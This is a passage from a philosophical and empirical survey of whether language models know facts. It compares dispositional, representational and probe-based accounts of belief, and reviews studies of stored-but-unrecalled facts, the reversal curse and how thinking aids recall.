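To a dispositionalist, internal structure doesn't matter as long as the dispositions are right. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, holds that each belief has a stereotype, the cluster of dispositions we associate with it. If Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, he will tend to say so, to look there when he wants one, to be surprised if it has gone, and to conclude that the fridge isn't empty. No single disposition is essential, and a person can match the stereotype more or less closely. Some failures to match it don't count against the belief. If Joe is stingy and tells a guest that he has no beer, he still believes he has some.

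Other failures leave people somewhere between believing and not believing. Ellen, who studied Spanish at school, sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but in conversation she correctly treats "anarquista" as masculine when the anarchist is a man. Schwitzgebel thinks that whether we should say she believes the rule depends on why we are asking. We can say that she does if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but we should say that she doesn't if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in Madrid. He thinks that once we have described all her dispositions, there is nothing more to discover about what she believes.

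Language models produce many cases like Ellen's, because small changes to a prompt can change their answers. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin" but complete "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with "Hamburg". Nothing in the second prompt seems to excuse the wrong answer. If the prompt had told the model to play a confused tourist, "Hamburg" would be more like Joe's denial. The comparison is less clear when a prompt switches off thinking, offers four cities to choose from, or gives the first letter of the answer.

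Somebody therefore has to decide which prompts count. With people, everyday life provides a rough standard, since we expect them to be awake, to understand the question and to have no strong reason to lie. A model has no everyday life to provide such a standard. The developer's default settings could serve instead, but developers change them, and many people use models with other settings.

Schwitzgebel could reply that his account already allows for this, because it makes belief depend partly on the purposes of the person attributing it. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot will mislead tourists should test it with the questions tourists ask, while someone checking whether it has retained a private phone number should try every prompt a determined user might think of. This reply is reasonable, but it makes "The model knows the number" an incomplete claim until we specify the prompts,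 and two researchers who choose different prompts can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. The choice matters most for facts that a model rarely states, because a few unusual prompts may be the only ones that elicit them.

His account also gives an important role to conscious experience, such as the feeling of surprise at an empty fridge. Nobody has established that language models have experiences. If they have none, they can match at most part of the stereotype for any belief.

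Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that dispositions don't explain behaviour. They think a speaker says "Berlin" because a stored representation is activated. They also hold that people store beliefs in separate fragments, which need not agree. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran north to south, that a certain railway ran east to west, and that the two were parallel. He used different beliefs on different occasions and so didn't notice the conflict.

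A model that answers both "Berlin" and "Hamburg" might likewise have learned two conflicting associations. Or it might have learned only the correct one, which the second wording doesn't trigger, so it gives the name of a large German city instead. A dispositionalist would describe the model the same way in both cases, even though it has learned something false only in the first.

This is an advantage of the representational view, but it depends on somebody finding the representation. A language model spreads each fact over many weights, and each weight contributes to many other facts, so the question of whether the model stores a particular fact may not always have the definite answer that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum expect.

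### Does Llama-3 know that platypuses are mammals?

All of this concerns belief, or something like it. Whether a model has knowledge also depends on what else we require. Fierro and colleagues adapted five definitions of knowledge for language models:

- **True belief.** The model is confident of something true. It also believes everything that follows from it, and nothing that contradicts it.
- **Justified belief.** The model is confident of something true, and there is a justification for its answer.
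- **Knowledge as basic.** The model has the fact in a "knowledge bank", and we can't analyse knowledge any further.
- **Intellectual virtue.** The model is confident of something true because its processing aims at the truth.
- **Useful belief.** The model is confident of something true and probably gets the relevant consequences right as well.

Fierro and colleagues tried some of these definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model made by Meta. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur and lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. The researchers concluded that the model fails the true-belief definition, because its answers about eggs imply that platypuses are not mammals. It passes the justified-belief definition, because it gave sound reasons when asked to explain its answer step by step. It also passes the useful-belief definition, because expecting a mammal not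 to lay eggs is nearly always right.

The contradiction is doubtful, because a zoologist might also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning that they generally don't. The true-belief definition has a deeper problem. It requires logical omniscience, and by that standard people would know very little arithmetic. The useful-belief definition avoids this problem by counting only relevant consequences. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) similarly uses a model's answers about neighbouring facts to estimate how likely a correct answer is to belong to a structured belief rather than stand alone.

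The definitions also differ over answers a model has never given. The crudest version of the knowledge bank, which Fierro and colleagues reject, equates what a model knows with what it outputs, so a model can't know anything it doesn't say. The justified-belief definition leaves more room for unstated knowledge, because a training document that states the answer could justify a retrieved answer, and a sound chain of reasoning could justify a constructed one. But if the model has not yet done the reasoning, the justification is only one it could give.

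Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists. Of the philosophers, 54% said that language models do not know things now and 11% said that they do. The computer scientists were almost evenly divided, with 31% saying no and 34% yes. More people in each group thought that models could know things in theory (24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists). The definition based on intellectual virtue was popular with both groups, although it is among the hardest to test in a model. The answers date from 2024, so they are better evidence of how experts use the word "know" than of what current models are like.

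### Umbrellas and other beliefs inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what conditions an internal state must meet to count as a belief. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief from behaviour don't work well on models. An economist can find out which of two events a person thinks is more likely by letting the person choose which one will earn them a dollar if it happens. A model can't collect the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would want to. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models did too little for anyone to infer their beliefs from their behaviour. That is less true of current models, which can carry out long tasks using other software.

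They propose four conditions, which a representation can meet to varying degrees. Accuracy means that it should mostly classify settled facts correctly. Accuracy alone is not enough, because the true sentences in any practical test set also tend to be the ones that are easy to check online. Coherence means that its classifications should be consistent with each other. A model that strongly believes that Paris is in France should strongly disbelieve that Paris is not in France, and some early attempts to read beliefs from hidden states failed on such negated sentences. Uniformity means that the same representation should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.

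For unspoken knowledge, the most important condition is that the model uses the representation. Suppose a model is asked whether someone going out in the rain should take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and it recommends the umbrella. Researchers then change its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, and it recommends the newspaper instead. This would be evidence that the model had been relying on that fact, even if it had never stated it.

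Uniformity is the easiest of the four to give up, because a belief can exist even if it is hard to find. Herrmann and Levinstein include it largely because a uniform representation would be easier for researchers to find and read. They cite some weak evidence that models represent truth differently in positive and negative sentences about cities, and they accept that a model that tracked truth in a more piecemeal way would have beliefs in some sense.

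Exact coherence would also be too strict a requirement for both people and models. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports little exact coherence in models' internal representations. It uses the formal theory as a standard and measures how far the representations depart from it, which fits the view that belief comes in degrees.

### Reciting the rules of chess and breaking them

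Broersen (2025), in *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, doubts that models meet anything like the condition of use. He grants that a chatbot knows what it tells us, roughly as a book contains knowledge, but argues that it doesn't act on this knowledge. His main example is a chatbot that recites the rules of chess perfectly and later makes an illegal move. He thinks the model learned to state the rules from texts about chess and to play from records of games, and that nothing connects the two abilities.

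Broersen supports this with a thought experiment in which we train a model on texts that misstate the rules of chess but record only legal games. The model would learn to state the wrong rules while playing legal moves, and it would have no way of noticing the conflict. Ordinary training makes a model's stated rules and its moves agree more often, because the people who wrote the texts followed the rules they described. He thinks this agreement is only a correlation, and that no amount of further training would turn it into a causal connection.

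The thought experiment shows that training could produce a model whose words and moves are disconnected, but not that ordinary training does. In ordinary texts the rules and the games agree, so a model might predict both more accurately by using some of the same internal structure for each. Herrmann and Levinstein warn against inferring how a system works from the goal of its training. Evolution, for example, favoured humans who left more descendants, but humans also came to track the truth about many things.

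Beckmann and Queloz describe a case in which predicting tokens did connect information with behaviour. Researchers trained a small network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered this representation, its choice of moves changed to fit the altered board. The network had never seen a board and could not have described one, so it is also a good example of a model using information that it never states.

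Broersen could answer that his claim is about knowledge that a chatbot can put into words, and the Othello network never stated a rule. The Eiffel Tower case is closer to what he asks for, because changing where the model said the tower was also changed the directions it gave. A model can also write out the rule for castling in its thinking before it chooses a move, and the rule can then influence the move. Broersen grants that instructions in a prompt can guide behaviour like this, but he objects that the model follows them only because it has learned to follow instructions. A person who follows a written rule also does so only because they have learned to follow instructions.

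Another possible reply is that people also fail to act on what they know. Broersen responds that a person will usually explain or correct the contradiction when somebody points it out, while a chatbot may apologise and then repeat the mistake. Whether a model corrects itself is a fair test of how well its knowledge and behaviour are connected, but a poor result would not show that they are unconnected. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) measures whether models' stated beliefs are coherent with their decisions.

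### Three cases that divide the accounts

A model may be unable to answer a question until the prompt supplies a strong cue, such as most of the sentence in which it learned the fact. Schwitzgebel describes a similar change in his memory of his old apartment's phone number. He could once recite it, later needed a prompt to recall it, and expected eventually to be able only to pick it out from a list. A dispositionalist would say that he is gradually losing the belief, while a representationalist could say that he is only gradually losing access to it.

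When a model answers correctly only after thinking, whether it already knew the answer depends on whether the thinking helped it retrieve a stored fact or construct a new answer. Applying Dennett's test of swift derivation to models also requires a limit on how much thinking counts as swift. The limit should probably allow a few words but not twenty pages.

The hardest case involves a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as whether an answer is correct, from a model's hidden states. A probe may predict this accurately even when the model's output gives no sign of it. But the information the probe detects may not affect what the model does. In that case it may not amount to knowledge, just as tree rings carry information about past rainfall without the tree knowing how much it rained.

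| Case | Storage | Derivability | Dispositional | Tacit knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact recalled only with a strong cue | Yes, if the cue helps the model retrieve the fact and doesn't simply let it guess | Yes, as an explicit belief, on the same condition | In between; it depends on whether prompts with the cue count | Yes, if one structure produces the fact in response to varied cues; no, if the model has only memorised a sequence of words |
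| An answer reached only by thinking | No, if the model constructs the answer; yes, if thinking helps it retrieve a stored one | Yes, if a little thinking is enough; unclear if it takes a lot | In between; the model can give the answer but can't rely on it when thinking is off | Perhaps of the method, if one structure handles all similar questions; not of a newly constructed answer |
| A verdict readable only by a probe | Undecided; the information is there, but it must also play the causal role of a belief | No, unless the model itself could derive the verdict from what it believes | No, unless the verdict affects the model's other answers or decisions | No, unless changing the internal state changes the model's behaviour as the verdict would predict |

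## Behavioural tests of facts a model has stored but cannot recall

Language models often fail to answer a plain question about a fact that they can produce in another setting. Calderon and colleagues used WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions about each, to measure how often this happens. They asked 13 models every question with thinking on and with thinking off, and sampled eight responses each time, for a total of about 4.5 million.

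### Ten questions about a bassist

To test whether a model encodes the fact that Bobby Paterson was the founding bassist of the Scottish band Love and Money, Calderon and colleagues give it the opening of the relevant Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and ask it to continue. A second task uses the same opening but ends with a question about the bassist's name. The passages are about 100 words long and resemble the text from which the model probably first learned the fact, since developers nearly always train on Wikipedia.

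The model gets four more questions without the article. Two direct questions, one formal and one in everyday wording, ask who the bassist was. Two reverse questions mention Paterson and ask for the band's name. Each of the four also has a multiple-choice version with three wrong options, which tests recognition.

The grade for a question $q$ is the share of correct responses among those that are clearly correct or incorrect:

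$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}$$

A model passes if the grade is above 0.5. It encodes a fact $f$ if it passes at least one of the two tasks that supply the article, $E_f$, and it knows the fact if it passes all four questions that don't, $Q_f$:

$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

One success is enough to count a fact as encoded because a model is unlikely to come up with "Bobby Paterson" unless it has stored something about him. A failure is much weaker evidence, since a model trained to chat may continue the article sensibly without naming anyone, which is why there is a second task. The standard for knowledge is stricter because we wouldn't usually say that someone knows who played bass in Love and Money if their answer depended on how we worded the question.

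The two standards would produce a gap even if all the questions were equally hard. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each question, independently of the others. It would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%. Real questions about the same fact aren't independent, and the failures that Calderon and colleagues found follow patterns that chance would not produce. Still, the difference between the share of facts encoded and the share known doesn't measure only how much a model has stored and can't recall.

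### Five profiles

The results of the two tests, with thinking on and off, give each fact one of five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for five of the models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were among the strongest models available for the study, and Gemma 3 is a family of smaller models from Google.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
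|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 43.5 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 20.3 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 10.9 | 12.2 | 19.0 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 1.6 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

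GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95% and 98% of the facts. Without thinking, GPT-5 fails to recall about 34% of all the facts despite encoding them, and Gemini 3 Pro about 26%. Thinking reduces these failures to 11–12%. Across the models trained to think, thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that a model encodes but can't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues report that it recovers only 5–15% of the facts that a model doesn't encode, although the figure calculated from the table is about 19% for GPT-5 mini.

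Calderon and colleagues also conclude that increasing a model's size helps it store facts more than it helps it recall them. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fall from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rise from 13% to 32%. But the largest model also has far more stored facts that it could fail to recall. The smallest model fails to recall about 90% of the facts it encodes, even with thinking, and the largest about 41%, so by this measure recall also improves a great deal with size.

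"Inference without encoding" is the profile closest to construction. Calderon and colleagues illustrate it with a model that has never stored where the band Oasis played its first concert. The model could recall that Oasis came from Manchester and that a club there called the Boardwalk booked new bands in the 1990s, and then answer "the Boardwalk". This would be construction, although the premises support only a good guess. Only about 17 facts fit this profile in GPT-5, and the model may have stored some of those without the encoding tasks detecting it.

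The small number is weak evidence about how often models construct answers in general. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that are hard to guess and take one step to state, so models had little opportunity to construct answers. A model has almost no way to work out the name of a bassist, whereas it can work out that Jakarta is bigger than a breadbox.

### Rare facts

Earlier researchers had found that models do badly on obscure facts and usually concluded that the models hadn't learned them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. It directly recalled only 63.3% of the obscure facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Thinking added 20 points to its recall of obscure facts and 11 to its recall of popular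 ones.

Page views are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text, but the result suggests that a model can store a fact after one or a few mentions, while recalling it from a short question takes many more. The smallest Gemma models, however, often don't store obscure facts at all.

### The reversal curse

In a 2024 paper, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that gave B and asked for A. They called this the reversal curse. A natural explanation is that training links A to B without linking B to A.

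WikiProfile shows a milder version of the curse in nearly every model. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. The wording of the questions made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. (Fouilhé and colleagues found very large effects of wording, but their prompts contained statements that contradicted what the model had learned.)

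On the multiple-choice questions, however, nine of the 13 models found the reverse versions easier than the direct ones, and the other four showed little difference. A model that can't name the band when given Paterson's name can often pick it from a list. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the association exists in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

However, the model can recognise the right answer without having learned the link in both directions. Once "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can recall the bassist from the band, which is the direction it learned. It can do the same for each of the other options and choose the one whose bassist is Paterson. It can also rule out Friends Again, a wrong option that the question mentions as the earlier band. So the multiple-choice results show that the model has stored the fact in a form it can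 use to check an answer, but not that it can recall the band from the name "Bobby Paterson" alone.

This could also explain why thinking nearly removes the curse. Thinking raised GPT-5's score by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. While thinking, a model can write down several Scottish bands of the 1980s and check who played in each. It would then be constructing the answer by searching, though it retrieved every fact it used.

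### Could a hundred words give the answer away?

These results depend on the claim that a model has stored a fact if it can complete the Wikipedia passage. The passage might instead contain enough information for the model to infer the answer. Calderon and colleagues switch thinking off for the encoding tasks to prevent this, but a model can still combine facts within a single forward pass, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it linked Dallas to Texas and Texas to Austin.

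They also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reject facts that were easy to guess from the passage. For example, its instructions ruled out "South Africa" as the missing end of a sentence saying that an airline is based in Johannesburg. But the instructions also listed "banana plants" as an excellent choice for a passage that begins by saying that Panama disease infects them. A model could perhaps guess that from the word "Panama" and general knowledge about crops, so the filter probably let some guessable facts through.

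The smallest Gemma model encodes only 14% of the facts, so not many of the passages reveal the answer to a model with very little knowledge. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because larger models have stored more facts but are also better at inference.

The results on questions without a passage are a stronger reply to the objection. With thinking off, GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded, so the evidence of storage depends on the hundred words for only the other 17%. With thinking on, that share falls to about 5%, although the model may have inferred some of the additional answers while thinking. Even if every doubtful case were a guess, GPT-5 would still have stored most of the facts in the benchmark. The objection weakens the evidence for recall failures more, because most of the doubtful cases are there.

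Completing a text doesn't prove that a model trained on it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models could still complete some passages word for word after filters had removed them from the training text. The models completed about 40% when the filter removed only exact matches, but about 1% when it also removed approximate matches. Most of these completions therefore seem to come from near-copies that the first filter missed. The tests used long passages, though, and a model is much more likely to guess a single name or date by luck.

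The most direct check would be to write similar passages about events after a model's training or people who don't exist. The model could not have stored those facts, so its success rate would show how often a passage gives the answer away.

### Why thinking helps when there is nothing to work out

It isn't obvious why thinking would help a model answer a question that takes only one step. In *Thinking to Recall*, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues investigated this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which all let the user turn thinking on or off. They used 1,000 short factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified, about 90% of which take one step, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which ask for things like a book's author or a person's spouse.

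They sampled 100 answers to each question and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. The advantage of thinking lasted up to 100 samples and often grew, and in some cases thinking nearly doubled Qwen3-32B's pass@k on SimpleQA-Verified. If thinking only made likely answers more likely, the model without thinking should have caught up as the number of samples grew. Thinking helped no more on questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning than on simple ones, although there were too few of the harder questions for a precise comparison.

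#### Repeating "Let me think."

Thinking may help because it gives the model more computation, regardless of what the model writes. To test this, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler can't record intermediate results, but the model still computes hidden states at each filler token and can use them when it produces the final answer.

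Filler, the sentence "Let me think." repeated many times, raised the accuracy of a single answer on SimpleQA-Verified from 20.6% to 26.2%. On EntityQuestions, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain doesn't come just from putting the model in thinking mode. For example, when asked what year the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted the chemist Mary Engle Pennington, the model wrongly answered 2019 without thinking. It was also wrong after a single "Let me think.", but gave the correct year, 2018, after many repeats.

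On a slightly smaller set of the SimpleQA-Verified questions, ordinary thinking scored 27.9%. Filler therefore seems to provide about three-quarters of the improvement in single-answer accuracy. But on SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved results only up to about 2,000 tokens, and results got worse beyond that. When the researchers combined the results for every number of samples from 1 to 100, weighting larger sample counts more heavily, no amount of filler matched ordinary thinking.

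#### Writing down related facts

The content of the thinking must account for the rest. The model more often listed candidate answers, recalled facts on the same topic or described searches it would run, although it had no search tool, than worked through a chain of deductions, which it seldom did. The researchers extracted the facts from each piece of thinking, removed any that repeated the question or stated its answer, and gave the remaining facts to the model with thinking off. These facts alone recovered most of the improvement in pass@k and worked much better than filler of the same length.

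The researchers call this factual priming, by analogy with human memory, in which thinking about one concept makes related ones easier to recall. The filter allowed a fact to mention the correct answer as long as the fact didn't connect that answer to the question, so a list could help just by containing the right name. When the researchers tried a stricter filter that removed every mention of the answer, the list helped less, but still clearly more than filler.

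#### Invented facts along the way

A model can also invent the related facts. The researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check each fact in the model's thinking for all 100 samples per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of final answers were correct when every fact was confirmed, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

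Part of this difference arises because obscure questions lead to more invented facts and more wrong answers. Among samples for the same question, the difference was much smaller but still there. This doesn't establish that the false facts caused the wrong answers, since both could result from the model starting with a wrong line of reasoning. Even so, keeping only the samples that contained at least one fact and no false ones raised expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%.

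### The tenth king of Nepal

When a model writes out related facts before answering, it can be unclear whether it retrieved the answer or constructed it. One example in *Thinking to Recall* asks for the tenth king of Nepal. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the wrong man with thinking off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the researchers gave it the list without the statement that Birendra was the tenth.

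This looks like construction, because a model that can recite the kings in order and count to ten can work out that Birendra was the tenth king without any text that says so. The Pennington example looks like retrieval, because 2018 can't be worked out from "Let me think." The extra computation seems to have helped the model recall a date it had already stored.

Most priming lies between the two. Ma and Hewitt (2026) suggest in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that a model might recall Canberra as the capital of Australia by first thinking of major cities and purpose-built capitals. Those facts make Canberra easier to recall but don't imply that it is the capital, so they would give little help to a model that had never learned to connect Canberra with "capital of Australia". The answer still depends on that stored association, so the model is retrieving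 it, using a cue it generated itself.

The WikiProfile results suggest that most of the answers thinking recovers are of this kind, because thinking helps far more with encoded facts than with others. That evidence isn't conclusive because, as Calderon and colleagues acknowledge, a model that hasn't stored a fact has probably also stored fewer of the related facts it would need to construct the answer.

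Ma and Hewitt provide some further evidence from training an open model, GPT-OSS-20B. They rewarded it for correct answers to trivia questions, without restricting how it reasoned. Its accuracy on new trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. Its thinking grew only from 94 tokens to 107 on average, and the correct answer often appeared earlier than before. We might expect longer and more careful reasoning if the training had taught it to work answers out. Ma and Hewitt note that the best thinking for this purpose is whatever helps the model recall the fact, even if it makes little sense as an argument.

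On the view that people believe only what they have stored, most of the answers that thinking recovers would then count as beliefs the model already had. The exceptions are answers like Birendra, and perhaps the answers to many of the reverse questions, which the model reaches by listing candidates and picking one.

### Correct answers that come second

Thinking is one way to bring out a stored fact. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took another, looking at the probable tokens that a model didn't choose. Asked for the capital of Washington State, a model may answer "Seattle" but also give a high probability to "Olympia". Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears among the $k$ most probable tokens.

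Llama-3-8B correctly answered fewer than 10% of the questions about the most popular tenth of topics in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. However, the correct answer was among the model's five highest-ranked tokens for 48% of these questions, and among its top hundred for over 90%, a measure called Hits@k. Tao and colleagues conclude that the model has stored much more than its answers show.

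These figures overstate what the model has stored, because a token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer. The token "John" would match every correct answer containing "John". With a hundred tokens to choose from, a model could score well by listing common names, without having stored anything about the person.

Tao and colleagues' test of "unsure" answers is more convincing. The prompt told the models to say "unsure" if they didn't know. The researchers then blocked that response, took the most probable token that could begin a real answer and let the model continue. Llama-3-70B's accuracy on the popular topics rose from 11.2% to 23.0%, though Mistral-7B's hardly changed. Some of the new correct answers may be lucky guesses, but guessing alone is unlikely to double a model's score on open questions. Llama-3-70B had apparently been answering "unsure"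 to some questions it could have answered correctly.

### Giving the model one token

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model is given only the first token of the correct answer. People who have a word on the tip of their tongue can often produce it once they hear its first sound. They tested 16 open models, from 270 million to 72 billion weights, on questions whose answers were at least two tokens long, so the model always had to supply part of the answer itself.

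Giving the models the first token of the correct answer fixed between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on questions in English, while giving them random tokens made them less accurate. The models were also most uncertain at the first token and much less so afterwards. Many of the errors therefore seem to happen when a model starts its answer, because a wrong first token leads it to complete a wrong answer.

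A model given the first token of an answer might guess the rest without having stored the fact, just as someone told that the host of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris without knowing anything about the Games. To control for this, Sok and colleagues paired questions that called for the same type of answer. They tested each question with the first token of its own answer and with the first token of its partner's answer, and compared pairs in which the model had assigned the two tokens similar probabilities. They also used only questions for which the correct first token wasn't among the model's top candidates.

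If the token were only a clue, the model should be equally confident continuing from either. The four models tested were more confident after the correct token in 60–67% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They seem to recognise some correct answers that they wouldn't have started themselves. The effect is modest, so information from the cue probably still explains a good part of the improvement.

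Recognizing a correct start also didn't help the models find the answer on their own. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B tried 36 different first characters and kept the answer it was most confident in. The correct answer was among the 36 candidates for two-thirds of the questions. Accuracy still barely improved, because the model was usually more confident in its original wrong answer. It could tell a correct start from an unfamiliar wrong one, but not from the wrong answer it already preferred.

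### Training a model to recall what it has stored

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tried to improve recall by changing the model instead of the prompt. They used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for correct answers, and told the models to answer without thinking. They also removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions, so the models couldn't learn the answers during training.

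Accuracy on the test questions rose by an average of about 27% relative to its starting level. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 30% to 46% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Part of this increase may come from learning what form the answers should take, such as a full date instead of a year. But the gains carried over to question sets written in different styles, which suggests that recall improved too.

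Before the training, the researchers had sampled 128 answers to each question. Of the Natural Questions that a model first got wrong, it answered about half correctly after training if the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of those samples. Even when the right answer had never appeared, the trained model gave it 6–13% of the time, which is plausible because 128 samples will often miss a rare answer. When the researchers drew up to 256 samples from each model, the original models nearly caught up with the trained ones, so training had mostly made the models give rare answers more often.

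This kind of training depends on the model sometimes producing the right answer. It brought no real improvement on SimpleQA, where the models initially answered only 4–5% of questions correctly.

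## Tests with questions no stored answer fits

Benchmarks of factual recall usually don't require a model to work anything out. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for instance, admits only questions that ask for a single fact and have an answer in Wikipedia. To compare constructed answers with retrieved ones, researchers need questions that draw on facts the model has learned but whose answers it has probably never seen. They can then keep the facts the same, add a condition or a step, and see whether the model makes more mistakes or depends more on thinking.

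### What an extra step should cost

Suppose a model has to get $k$ steps right to reach an answer, and each step succeeds with probability 0.9 whatever happens on the others. Its chance of a correct answer is

$$P(k) = 0.9^k$$

If a model gets each step right with probability 0.9, independently of the other steps, an answer it constructs is right with probability 0.81 for two steps, 0.73 for three, 0.59 for five and 0.35 for ten. Retrieval takes one step, however many conditions the question contains. If the model had learned from a web page that *Sula* is Toni Morrison's only one-word title starting with S, the condition about the number of words would add no step, and the model's accuracy would stay at 0.9.

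Steps are rarely independent in practice, because a model that knows an author's work well tends to get every step right, and one that hardly knows the author tends to get several wrong. If a model never fails on half the authors and succeeds at each step with probability 0.8 on the other half, its average for a single step is still 0.9, but it gets 55% of ten-step questions right instead of 35%. Some mistakes also don't affect the answer, since a model that misdates *Sula* by a year will still put it in the right decade. But joining the steps may itself be difficult, and then accuracy will fall much faster than the formula predicts.

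A fall in accuracy on questions with more conditions doesn't prove that the model was constructing its answers. Such questions are rarer in training text, so a model that relied on stored answers would have fewer to retrieve. They also tend to have fewer correct answers, which makes them harder to guess. We therefore have to look at the size of the fall and the kinds of mistakes that come with it.

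### First letters and last letters

Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Satisfies*, asked Llama-2 models for English words that start with one given letter and end with another. The models succeeded less often when fewer words fit, which we would expect whether they were constructing answers or guessing. Answers were also wrong more often when attention, the mechanism that moves information between token positions, carried little information from the words that stated a condition to the position where the answer began. To predict whether an answer would meet every condition, the researchers multiplied their estimates for the separate conditions, treating them as independent. The product predicted errors about as well as the model's own confidence did. But attention was just as closely linked to accuracy when the models gave basketball players' years of birth,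 which takes only retrieval, so the link can't be used to distinguish constructed answers from retrieved ones.

KITAB, the set of questions about authors' books, comes closer to separating the two. Abdin and colleagues asked GPT-4 each question in three ways: from memory, with an instruction to list all the author's books first, and with a complete list of the books in the prompt. The table shows the results, as percentages, for questions with one condition besides the author.

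| | From memory | Own list first | Full list in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles that meet the condition | 51 | 49 | 78 |
| Titles by the author that fail it | 24 | 19 | 21 |
| Titles not by the author | 26 | 33 | 0 |
| Share of the correct books found | 24 | 26 | 70 |
| Completely correct answers | 8 | 8 | 31 |

About a quarter of the titles GPT-4 gave from memory were real books that failed the condition. A model that only retrieved titles associated with the author's name would often make this mistake. But the proportion hardly changed when GPT-4 had the full list of books and only had to pick the right ones, so many of these mistakes must come from checking titles against the condition.

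When GPT-4 answered from memory, 9% of the titles it gave for first-letter questions were by the author but failed the condition, compared with 54% for last-letter questions. Abdin and colleagues point out that a model writes a title from left to right, so it can use a required first letter to choose its first token but has to look ahead to meet a last-letter condition. (Claude 3.5 Haiku does look ahead when it writes rhyming verse.) Retrieval could also explain the gap, because catalogues are often alphabetical but are not sorted by the last letter of the title. However, the gap remained when the full list was in the prompt and the model didn't have to remember a catalogue, with figures of 20% and 69%.

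Telling GPT-4 to list the author's books first barely helped, because 42% of the titles it listed were not by the author. Some of the false titles fitted the condition so well that the model seemed to have invented them to meet it. An author's fame also helped less than it does with plain recall. GPT-4 attributed fewer false titles to well-known authors than to the most obscure ones, but it was not clearly better at meeting the conditions. A model that retrieved whole answers should have done better on authors people have written more about.

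Later models check conditions much more reliably. In *Eureka* (2024), 89% of the titles Llama 3.1 405B gave met a single condition when the full list was in the prompt. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) compares Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, with a version trained to think. With the list, thinking raised the share of titles that met the condition from 88.5% to 93.8%, and the share of the correct books found from 68% to 75%. From memory, the share of titles that met the condition rose from 19% to 23%, but the share of the correct books found fell from 8% to 5%. For OpenAI's o3-mini, which also thinks, 94% of titles met the condition with the list and 38% without it. Without the list, it found only 4% of the correct books.

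So thinking improves checking but does little for titles the model can't recall. This would be odd if models retrieved the whole answer at once, because the task would then have no separate parts for thinking to affect differently. The larger models of 2026 have surely stored more titles than Phi-4, which would raise the scores that depend on memory without changing this argument.

### Addition in base 9, and problems with one number changed

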